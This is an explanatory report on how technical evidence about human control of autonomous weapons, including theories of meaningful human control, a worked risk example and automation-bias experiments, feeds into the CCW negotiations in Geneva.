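# How technical evidence on human control of weapon systems feeds into arms control negotiations

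## The talks on autonomous weapons and how technical evidence reaches them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether such weapons need their own rules, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the disagreement is about how much control a human must keep over a weapon that picks its own target, and what would count as control. Engineers, psychologists and armed forces have studied parts of that question in experiments, in trials and in war. Whether their findings affect what diplomats write depends partly on the procedures of the talks, which give governments most of the say.

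### The weapons and the law on their use

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle before it strikes. Suppose a soldier launches one to look for armoured vehicles inside a fixed area during the next half hour. Its software compares sensor readings of the ground with a stored description of an armoured vehicle, and the munition dives when the match is close enough. The soldier chose the area, the period and the type of target, but not the specific vehicle, and may learn only afterwards which one it was. If the same aircraft sends back video and waits for a person to approve each strike, it is not working as an autonomous weapon.

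The Geneva talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes targets or actions which a human must approve. One example is a program that searches drone footage and gives an officer a ranked list of buildings. An article in Asia Times makes a similar distinction, saying that AI already shapes how people perceive targets and risk, while an autonomous weapon goes beyond influencing their judgement. The Geneva group deals with weapons, while other initiatives deal with decision support. One of them is REAIM, a series of summits led by the Netherlands and South Korea, according to Just Security's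 *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a member of the US delegation from 2022 to 2025. This division creates a problem for researchers who study human control. An officer who approves a machine's proposals within seconds may have little more control than the soldier with the loitering munition, yet a study of that officer concerns a system outside the group's main subject.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its duties come up constantly in the talks:

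- Distinction: attackers must direct force at combatants and military objects, never at civilians.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

Each duty depends on facts that somebody has to know or estimate. For the loitering munition, distinction depends on how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Proportionality depends on who is near the vehicle when the munition dives, perhaps twenty minutes after the soldier last had information about the area. Precautions depend on whether the soldier can still call the munition back and would notice a reason to. The law puts these duties on people. At an online consultation in May 2025, the United States and the campaign group Article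 36 both objected to wording that seemed to assign them to the machine, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they are right, and few lawyers would disagree, error rates alone cannot show that an attack was lawful, because that also depends on what the person in charge understood about those rates.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check, before they field a new weapon, whether it would break the law in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, this legal review needs test results. The state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself. UNODA (2024), the UN's disarmament office, notes that the Geneva group has recognised the importance of this duty and in 2023 encouraged states to exchange good practice. The exchange is voluntary, so other delegations may never see the most detailed evidence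 about how a weapon behaves.

### The convention and its group of experts

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its restrictions on particular weapons are in five protocols, so a treaty on autonomous weapons under the CCW would probably be a sixth protocol.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that they adopt nothing if any one of them objects. Many other forums can settle a dispute by majority vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". The convention's one provision for majorities is Article 8(2), which requires a conference to negotiate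 a new protocol if most parties, and at least 18, agree to hold it. Holding the conference does not guarantee that the parties will adopt a protocol.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the work since 2017. Every CCW party may take part, and usually 80 to 100 do. Despite the group's name, they are represented by diplomats, lawyers and military officers rather than independent specialists. States outside the convention, international organisations, academics and campaign groups attend as observers. They can speak and submit papers, but their agreement is not needed for consensus.

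Until 2023 the parties renewed the group's mandate every year. Anything the delegates had not agreed by the last night was left out of the report, and the next year's talks began largely afresh. The parties then gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be a treaty or a declaration. In response, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text, a single draft that he revised from session to session. It includes a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under that rule, delegates can still drop a technical requirement in September that nobody opposed in March, as part of a bargain about something else.

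Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the earlier steps in the table below, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) covers the last one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | CCW parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons |
| 2014–2016 | Three informal meetings take place and report to the parties |
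| 2016 | The Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE |
| 2019 | The parties endorse eleven guiding principles |
| 2021 | The GGE fails to agree on conclusions |
| November 2023 | The parties give the GGE its three-year mandate |
| 2024 | The chair introduces the rolling text |
| 4 September 2026 | The GGE adopts its final report by consensus |
| 21 November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and leaves the legal form open |

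### The camps

Governments divide roughly three ways over what the talks should produce. The largest camp wants a binding treaty. At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one. The number of supporters depends on the question. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts general support for a binding instrument at 130 states, and support for negotiating on the basis of the group's text at 76, including a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, so its classification of vague statements deserves some caution, but its lists of states are public.

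A second camp is ready to keep working on a text without deciding its legal form. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United Kingdom asked for a way forward "that can command broad support" and China asked for a mandate that all sides can accept, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The third camp holds that existing law is enough. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Türkiye said the text creates no legal standards beyond existing IHL and should not become the basis of a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of the group's closing session. The United States prefers voluntary norms and has also proposed spelling out in detail what existing law requires.

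States divide differently over human control than over a treaty. Treaty supporters favour the phrase "meaningful human control", which roughly means enough control for people to foresee, direct and answer for a weapon's effects. According to Digital Watch, by November 2024 the rolling text contained a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and by May 2025 the order had changed to "human judgement and control". In the consultation that Varella describes, Australia accepted the compromise and agreed with the United States that human control is not a separate legal requirement, only a means of obeying the law. Brazil, which wants a treaty, and France and Germany all said that direct control at the moment of attack is not always necessary. Even Russia listed forms that control might take, such as limits on targets, area and duration, but added that each state should choose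 for itself. Most delegations seem to accept that a person can exercise some control in advance. Researchers can test how much of that control remains when the munition dives.

### How evidence enters, and who decides

The group's 2023 mandate, restated in the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, requires it to work by "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects". The mandate does not name the experts or specify who should choose them. In practice, evidence reaches the group by several routes, and a different gatekeeper decides what gets through on each.

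National working papers are the most formal of these, and the government that signs a paper decides what goes into it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows their range. Brazil submitted a paper on a robotics standard from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and asked how it might serve as a basis for confidence-building. Eleven European states submitted a joint paper on the "human element", and the United States submitted one on what autonomy in a weapon means. Another group of eleven, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, proposed draft articles based on IHL. Nobody referees these papers, so a state can report a successful trial without its data or leave out a failed one. States also submitted very few papers in the decisive year. The meeting page of UNODA (2026) lists five working papers,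 and only two came from states, Egypt and Türkiye. The others came from the chair, the Red Cross and a non-governmental organisation called Human Flag Association.

Governments also present evidence when they speak at the talks. Automated Decision Research counted interventions by 49 countries in March 2026, but only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil made ten or more. Delegations include technical and military staff, but these staff speak for their governments. Outside specialists more often speak on panels held alongside the formal meetings, and each panel's host chooses the speakers. In March 2024, for example, Australia organised four expert presentations on the legal review of autonomous weapons.

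The chair can also bring technical evidence into the talks himself. Before the May 2025 consultation, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a background paper on human control and on the functions that make a weapon autonomous, with five loitering munitions among its examples. The draft text at the time covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted to put "identify" back in. Austria checked the chair's examples and replied that adding the word would leave only one of the five munitions counted as autonomous. The United States said that loitering munitions generally can identify targets, whereas an old contact mine explodes when anything touches it. The Red Cross thought that identifying and selecting are usually a single process and that using both words would create a loophole.

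Part of this dispute was factual, and someone who knew the software could explain what the five munitions do between launch and impact. But delegations argued mostly about what the verbs meant, and by December "identify" was in the draft. The episode is typical of how technical material works in the talks, since the chair's examples showed the consequences of a word but did not settle which word to use.

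Delegates also challenged the paper's claims about people. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, disputed the claim that a kill switch raises no problems and suggested returning to earlier discussions of confirmation bias. Human Rights Watch said the switch's value depends on how much time the operator has to use it. The Interagency Institute added that control means little once operations move faster than people can think. An experiment could test each of these statements, but in the consultation they counted as positions, alongside everyone else's.

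The chair's greater power comes from writing the drafts. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session's first day, contains his account of the preceding months. He issued a new rolling text on 5 June, consulted the parties twice and the observers once, circulated a draft report on 7 July, and sent further suggestions on 11 August, which he discussed in three more consultations. He opened the session by saying that "this week we cannot afford lengthy and conceptual discussions". With 30 hours of meeting time left, he had good reason to say so, but it meant that a study published that August came too late to be considered, however relevant it was.

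The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the observer most closely involved in the drafting. It has a recognised role as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL), and states sometimes work directly on wording it has drafted, as they did on the last day of the September 2025 session, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. For the final session, the ICRC (2026) reviewed the draft elements, explained why states should keep them, and proposed additions such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants a binding treaty, and delegations read its papers with that in mind.

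Research institutes mostly work through side events, which are optional for delegates. In March 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's own institute for disarmament research, previewed a field manual with scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, each with legal questions. It also ran workshops on four mornings during the last session. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and Canada's defence department presented a report on how armed forces buy military AI. These events can teach diplomats a good deal, but UNIDIR's scenarios are exercises in applying the law and contain no measurements of how any weapon or operator performs.

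Campaign groups also hold side events and brief delegations in writing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) circulated a guide to the year's remaining steps, with a count of the states that were ready to negotiate. Universities have no fixed place in the talks, so academics come as observers, join someone else's panel, or hope that a delegation will cite them.

All of these outsiders depend on access to the talks, which has been uneven. Under the mandate of 2024 to 2026, the chair usually held his informal consultations with parties and observers separately. The joint meeting of May 2025 was an exception, and Varella, who works for the peace organisation that publishes the reports, welcomed it. Observers did not receive the dates of the next two consultations with the parties. In January 2026, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026), the chair again met observers separately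 and presented his team's latest changes to the text. Separate meetings allow an engineer to comment on a draft, but not to answer a government's claim about what the technology can do when the government makes it. They also make the public record less detailed, because observers write most of the detailed accounts of informal meetings.

The formal sessions are open to observers on terms that Russia has repeatedly contested. When the last session of the GGE began, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that non-governmental participants would not "politicise" the work or accuse states, and its delegate said its agreement would lapse if they did. In November it went further and asked that observers speak only in one slot at the end of the day, which any party could have stopped by complaining of a breach. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal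 rules on AI weapons*, Russia's target was the European Union, an observer that often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The condition would also have covered the ICRC and scientists. Ireland called it "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Two annual CCW meetings ended without an agenda over this dispute, and on 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The delegates eventually worked out the new mandate behind closed doors, in the early hours of a Saturday (Løvold, 2026).

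No standing scientific body serves the talks. When in den Bosch presented the group's report in September 2026, he thanked the United Nations, the ICRC, other international organisations, civil society and academia for their expertise, and the United Kingdom asked that any future process keep drawing on such knowledge. None of the contributors he thanked is responsible for collecting the studies on human control, judging their quality and telling delegations what the studies jointly support. A government that dislikes a finding can ignore it or submit its own paper, and the group has no agreed way to decide which is better founded.

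## Theory: definitions of human control that can be tested

A delegation can support "human control" without saying how to recognise it in a particular weapon. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have proposed conditions that a tester could check, at least in part. The loitering munition described earlier, which searches for an armoured vehicle for half an hour, is a good case for trying out these conditions.

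### A British pledge and a phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on its own sensor readings, and considered this "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

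The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal review, saw that the two positions were inconsistent. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why any specific object is proposed as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

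The soldier launches the loitering munition deliberately and can be held accountable for the launch, but cannot know beforehand why the munition will later select one vehicle rather than another. Article 36 did not treat this lack of information as disqualifying in every case. It acknowledged that anti-missile guns on ships already fire automatically, and that people who defend their use point to the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and how long the system runs. It criticized British doctrine for giving no guidance on how tightly to limit the area and duration.

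The words "individual attacks" also matter a good deal. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration. Lawyers disagree about whether half an hour of searching counts as one attack. Diplomats soon dropped the words. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that without them people could take "meaningful human control" to mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or over each attack. The soldier, for example, has a fair amount of control over the munition as a piece of equipment but very little over which vehicle it selects.

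### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on the philosophy of free will to explain what makes control meaningful. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of "guidance control", which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of help may recognise a reason to go out but be unable to act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and cannot blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon's software as part of the process by which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

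The tracking condition is that the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This holds however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effect. To say what responding means, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Applied to the munition, the condition has two parts:

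- The software must follow the facts. If an armoured vehicle were there, it would report one, and if there were only a tractor, it would not.
- The munition must also follow the reasons for the attack. If the crew had climbed out and surrendered, or an ambulance had pulled up alongside, it would hold off.

A high score on ordinary test images does not establish either part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that learned armoured vehicles from pictures of muddy fields could fail in the same way. A tester can check for this by changing one thing at a time, such as putting the tank on a road and the tractor in the mud. The condition allows for imperfect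 software, since it requires only satisfactory responses, with a threshold reasonable for the purpose, but nobody has said what that threshold is for a loitering munition.

The tracing condition concerns people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
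- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The term comes from cases like drunk driving. At the moment of the crash the driver may be incapable of responsible choice, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. For the munition, it might trace back to the soldier, to the commander who set the area or to an engineer who approved the software. One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all mean well, but none of them satisfies the condition. An examiner could test for this by asking the soldier and the commander which objects the software confuses with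 tanks, and who would answer for a strike on such an object.

Their account bears on a dispute about when a person must exercise control. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in time and space. But they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough for those procedures to be sufficient. On their account, the half-hour search could in principle be under meaningful human control, given a suitable place and a well-trained commander.

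### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn these conditions into something engineers could design for. The group, all at Delft University of Technology, included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers. They derived four properties by structured brainstorming. Their examples were automated cars and hiring software, so the table extends their work by applying the properties to a weapon.

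| Property | What it requires | For the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | An explicit statement of where the system can work and where it ought to work, with means of keeping it there | A written limit to open country away from the town, and a geofence that the munition cannot cross |
| Compatible representations | People and software share a usable picture of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The soldier knows which tractors the software confuses with tanks |
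| Ability and authority | Nobody has more authority than ability to control the system, or more responsibility than authority | If the soldier is responsible for calling off a bad strike, the radio link and the time available must make that possible |
| Explicit links | People know at the time that a decision is theirs, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | The soldier treats the launch as a decision to strike, and an investigator can find out who set the area and the target type |

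Ability and authority is probably the easiest of these to test. A soldier who is authorized to recall the munition but can't because the enemy is jamming the radio link has authority without ability, and a trial can measure how often that happens. The explicit links are more demanding than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend on logs and other records as well as a person's understanding.

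The group think that a system which completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but they do not think that having all four is enough. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of each a given use requires. A procurement officer could use the table as a checklist, but would still have to decide how large the munition's search area may be.

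### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

In SIPRI (2020), a joint report with the Red Cross, Boulanin and colleagues examined that kind of decision. They drew on the law, military practice and a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm, where experts worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They started from a feature that is also central to the official position in ICRC (2021): the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. They concluded that users can compensate for this with three types of control.

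Control over the weapon's parameters covers the type of target, the area and duration of the search, the weapon's effects and what it does when something goes wrong. The soldier might restrict the munition to tracked vehicles with a turret, limit its search to ten minutes instead of thirty, and have it disarm itself if it drifts outside the search area.

Control over the environment means using the weapon where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out while it operates. Navies can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships by radio. This is much harder on land, where a soldier who launches a munition over farmland can rarely close the roads. Armies put fences and warning signs around minefields, but SIPRI judged that these measures had failed to reduce the risk to civilians, and the Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

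The remaining type is control through human–machine interaction, in which someone watches the weapon and can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues thought the law requires supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" settings. They also warned that people supervise machines badly and that one person may not be enough. They cited a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer, or three people for one munition with one payload. They added that if a supervisor merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice, a nominally remote-controlled weapon is really an autonomous one "masquerading" as something else.

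The types of control can partly replace one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the video link, the soldier cannot count on supervising the munition and must choose a smaller area or a narrower target type. The scenarios produced no combination of controls that suits every case, so the report instead gives a general test: users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack. Puscas, a researcher at UNIDIR, reports that participants in the Geneva talks now widely accept the three types as practical limits on autonomous weapons.

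### What a larger search area does to the risk

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that no real target is present, perhaps because the tanks left an hour ago. Each square kilometre contains 4 civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and the software has a 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. It examines every vehicle once, and its errors are independent.

In a search area of *A* square kilometres, the munition examines 4*A* vehicles, so the expected number of wrong acceptances is 4*A* × 0.005. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^(4*A*), because the software avoids a mistake only if it is right about every vehicle.

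| Search area | Similar civilian vehicles | Expected wrong acceptances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km² | 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 km² | 40 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 km² | 400 | 2 | about 87% |

The software is the same in every row, so a commander can learn very little about the risk of a mission from the software's error rate alone. A soldier who wanted to keep the chance of a mistake at about 5% would have to limit this munition to 2.5 km².

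A limit on the number of engagements works differently because it takes effect only after the first strike. Suppose that an aircraft with several missiles searches the 100 km². Without a limit, it would strike 2 civilian vehicles on average. With a limit of one engagement, it can strike at most one, but the chance that it strikes one is still about 87%. A loitering munition with a single warhead has this limit built in.

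The soldier can lower the chance of a first error by reducing the number of similar vehicles, through a smaller area or a road closure, or by narrowing the target description, which lowers the chance that each one is accepted. Supervision can also lower the chance of a wrong strike. If a supervisor stopped half of the wrong acceptances in time, that chance would fall from 18% to about 10% over 10 km², and from 87% to 63% over 100 km². Experiments are needed to find out whether supervisors can stop even half.

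A longer search also raises the risk. If the munition examined each of the 40 vehicles in the smaller area three times, and its errors on each pass were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from 18% to 45%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since software that mistakes a van for a target once will probably do so again. This makes the true figure harder to calculate and is a reason to test with the vehicles that people drive in the area. A real tank in the area would lower the risk somewhat, because the munition might find it first and end its search.

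### Predictable to whom, and in what sense

The example also shows that "predictable" is an ambiguous requirement. The manufacturer may know the 0.5% figure exactly, while the soldier still cannot tell whether this flight will hit a civilian's van. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja examines the term in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The competing conceptions include technical and operational predictability. Roughly, technical predictability means that the system performs as it did in tests, and operational predictability means that people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. The munition could do well on the technical measure and badly on the operational one. SIPRI pointed out that even simple rule-based software has this problem, because the result of any output depends on the weapon's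 surroundings at that moment. Software that keeps learning after launch is also harder to predict technically.

Reliability is the older standard. Testing and field experience can establish it to some degree for automated weapons, according to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, but software is notoriously unreliable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) argues for judging a system's reliability for a given task and a particular user. The munition might be reliable for an experienced crew hunting tanks in a desert but unreliable for a new crew hunting them among farms. A delegation that calls a weapon "reliable" therefore tells the others very little unless it names the task and the user.

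Liivoja sees two advantages in predictability as a legal standard. It has a basis in existing humanitarian law, since nobody can limit effects they cannot foresee, and engineers can assess it. He also lists several difficulties: the term is open-ended, criteria are hard to set in advance, the concept overlaps with reliability, traceability and explainability, and armed forces want to be unpredictable to their enemies. The last difficulty seems the least serious, because a munition can surprise the enemy while its own crew can predict what it will do, and a treaty could require predictability only for the crew.

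Setting criteria is harder. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (UNIDIR, 2020), Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate in a given use and how anyone could assure it. UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines*, noted that it was still unclear how such thresholds "could be measured and enforced". Six years later, Liivoja advises that a future instrument should spell out what predictability requires instead of using the word as an undefined label. For the munition, that might mean setting a maximum chance of a wrong strike for each mission and stating the conditions under which the figure holds.

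### Is the concept too vague, or beside the point?

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and some add that it ignores how armed forces plan and conduct operations. The charge of vagueness has some merit, since governments with widely differing positions have endorsed some version of the phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reply that its "constructive ambiguity" was useful because it let delegates talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They treat the phrase as a placeholder and set out to give it more precise content.

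Tracking, tracing and the three types of control fill much of that gap but leave others. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the tracking and tracing framework that he thought needed resolving before designers could use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons a system should track, a question on which they expect people with different values to disagree. The charge of vagueness is therefore much weaker against the concept than it was, but it still mostly holds against the thresholds. Researchers know fairly well what to measure on the munition but have no agreed figure for how much is enough. Humanitarian law has a similar gap, since no treaty says how many civilian deaths are "excessive", but a weapons tester, unlike a judge, needs a number.

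A different criticism accepts that the concept is clear but holds that it is unnecessary. The United States and Australia have argued that control is a means of obeying the law, which concerns whom an attack harms. On this view, if a weapon strikes only lawful targets and causes no excessive harm, it should not matter how much a person controlled it. The British doctrine note of 2011 relied on a similar idea. SIPRI found a group of experts at the Stockholm workshop who reasoned similarly. They saw technology as the only limit to autonomy, so users would need less control as weapons improved.

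Others at the workshop replied that the law itself requires human judgement. To decide whether expected harm to civilians is excessive, someone has to weigh it against military advantage, which is a different kind of thing, and sensor readings cannot settle that. Article 36 made a related argument in 2013 that the rules of war have authority because people choose to follow them when they could do otherwise, and a machine makes no such choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that good results on average do not establish who should answer for a bad one. They accept that control does not guarantee lawful effects. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

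The two groups would disagree about a munition that made fewer mistakes than a trained soldier. Those who see control as a means could accept letting it search a wider area with less supervision, while the others would still want a person to judge each attack. Testing the weapon cannot settle this, because they disagree about what the law is for. The dispute has less practical effect with today's weapons. Boulanin and colleagues report that both groups expected users, at a minimum, to control the weapon's parameters, its environment and its interaction with people. Measuring how well those controls work is therefore useful to a government on either side.

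### How the ideas reached Geneva

Article 36 circulated a memorandum to delegates at the first informal meeting in 2014. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) described an emerging consensus that the form of human control should be the main subject of the talks. In August 2018 the United States submitted a paper on "human–machine interaction" and Britain one on "human machine touchpoints". The Red Cross followed in November with a paper on "the element of human control", and Australia described its own "system of control" in March 2019. These papers tend to spread control over a weapon's whole life, from research to the review after a strike, as did the group's 2018 report. SIPRI objected that careful work at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The designer of the soldier's munition, for example, cannot know how many tractors will be in the fields that afternoon.

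By July 2024 the rolling text included much of this. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces that version, which would require states to limit the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, and the number of engagements. These limits are close to the parameters in the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme, although the text contained no figures and no requirement to keep civilians out of the area. Article 36 welcomed the limit on target types because civilian vehicles may match a weapon's target profile, which is the risk in the worked example.

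The same draft required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", but the group later failed to agree on this wording. "Traceable" here describes the weapon's effects, whereas the tracing condition requires a person who understood the weapon and knew that they would be accountable for it. A complete set of logs would not show that such a person existed.

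The chair's 2025 background paper treated human control and the critical functions together. In September he issued "additional thoughts" on the critical functions alone (listed in Reaching Critical Will's documents for the year). Delegates could not define what a person must control without also defining what the machine does, and their argument in May over the word "identify" was partly about this difficulty.

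## Experiments on people who supervise weapons and targeting software

In the worked example of the loitering munition, a supervisor who stopped half of its wrong choices would have reduced the danger to civilians considerably. Experiments by psychologists and engineers give some idea of how often people stop a machine's wrong choices. Most of these experiments use decision-support software, and none of those described here involved a live weapon. They are still relevant to autonomous weapons because a soldier watching a munition's video feed has much the same job as someone reviewing the software's proposals. The soldier must judge the machine's choice, often in seconds, and overrule it if it is wrong.

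People who supervise weapons and targeting software can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may follow a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission, or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alert, an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject sound advice. A supervisor who rejected everything would never follow a wrong recommendation, so a useful experiment also has to count how often people reject sound ones.

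### Planning missile strikes

Older military research led by the engineer Mary Cummings examined the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain analyzed each of the controllers' decisions to determine which ones software should take over. They then tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid and found a potential for automation bias.

Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied how time pressure affects a strike planner, who has to match missiles with missions under many constraints. They expected people under time pressure to rely on the software to cope with the extra work. Participants did use it significantly more often when time was short, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. Because asking software for help with a complicated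 plan is not in itself a mistake, the experiment leaves open whether time pressure also increases uncritical use.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

An aircraft identification task gives clearer results, because each answer is right or wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it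 had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the round was harder, and about 2 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested.

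Switching answers is an error only if the first answer was right, so these figures measure reliance on the adviser rather than bias. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The survey probably shows more about who listens to an AI than about how often the AI misleads a competent supervisor.

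Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. In the easier rounds, where a careful observer could verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

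Even the adjusted figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, but the rates seem to include rounds in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. If first answers were about as accurate as during practice, civilians who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice roughly a third of the time, and cadets roughly a tenth. The gap between the groups would then be wider than in the published rates.

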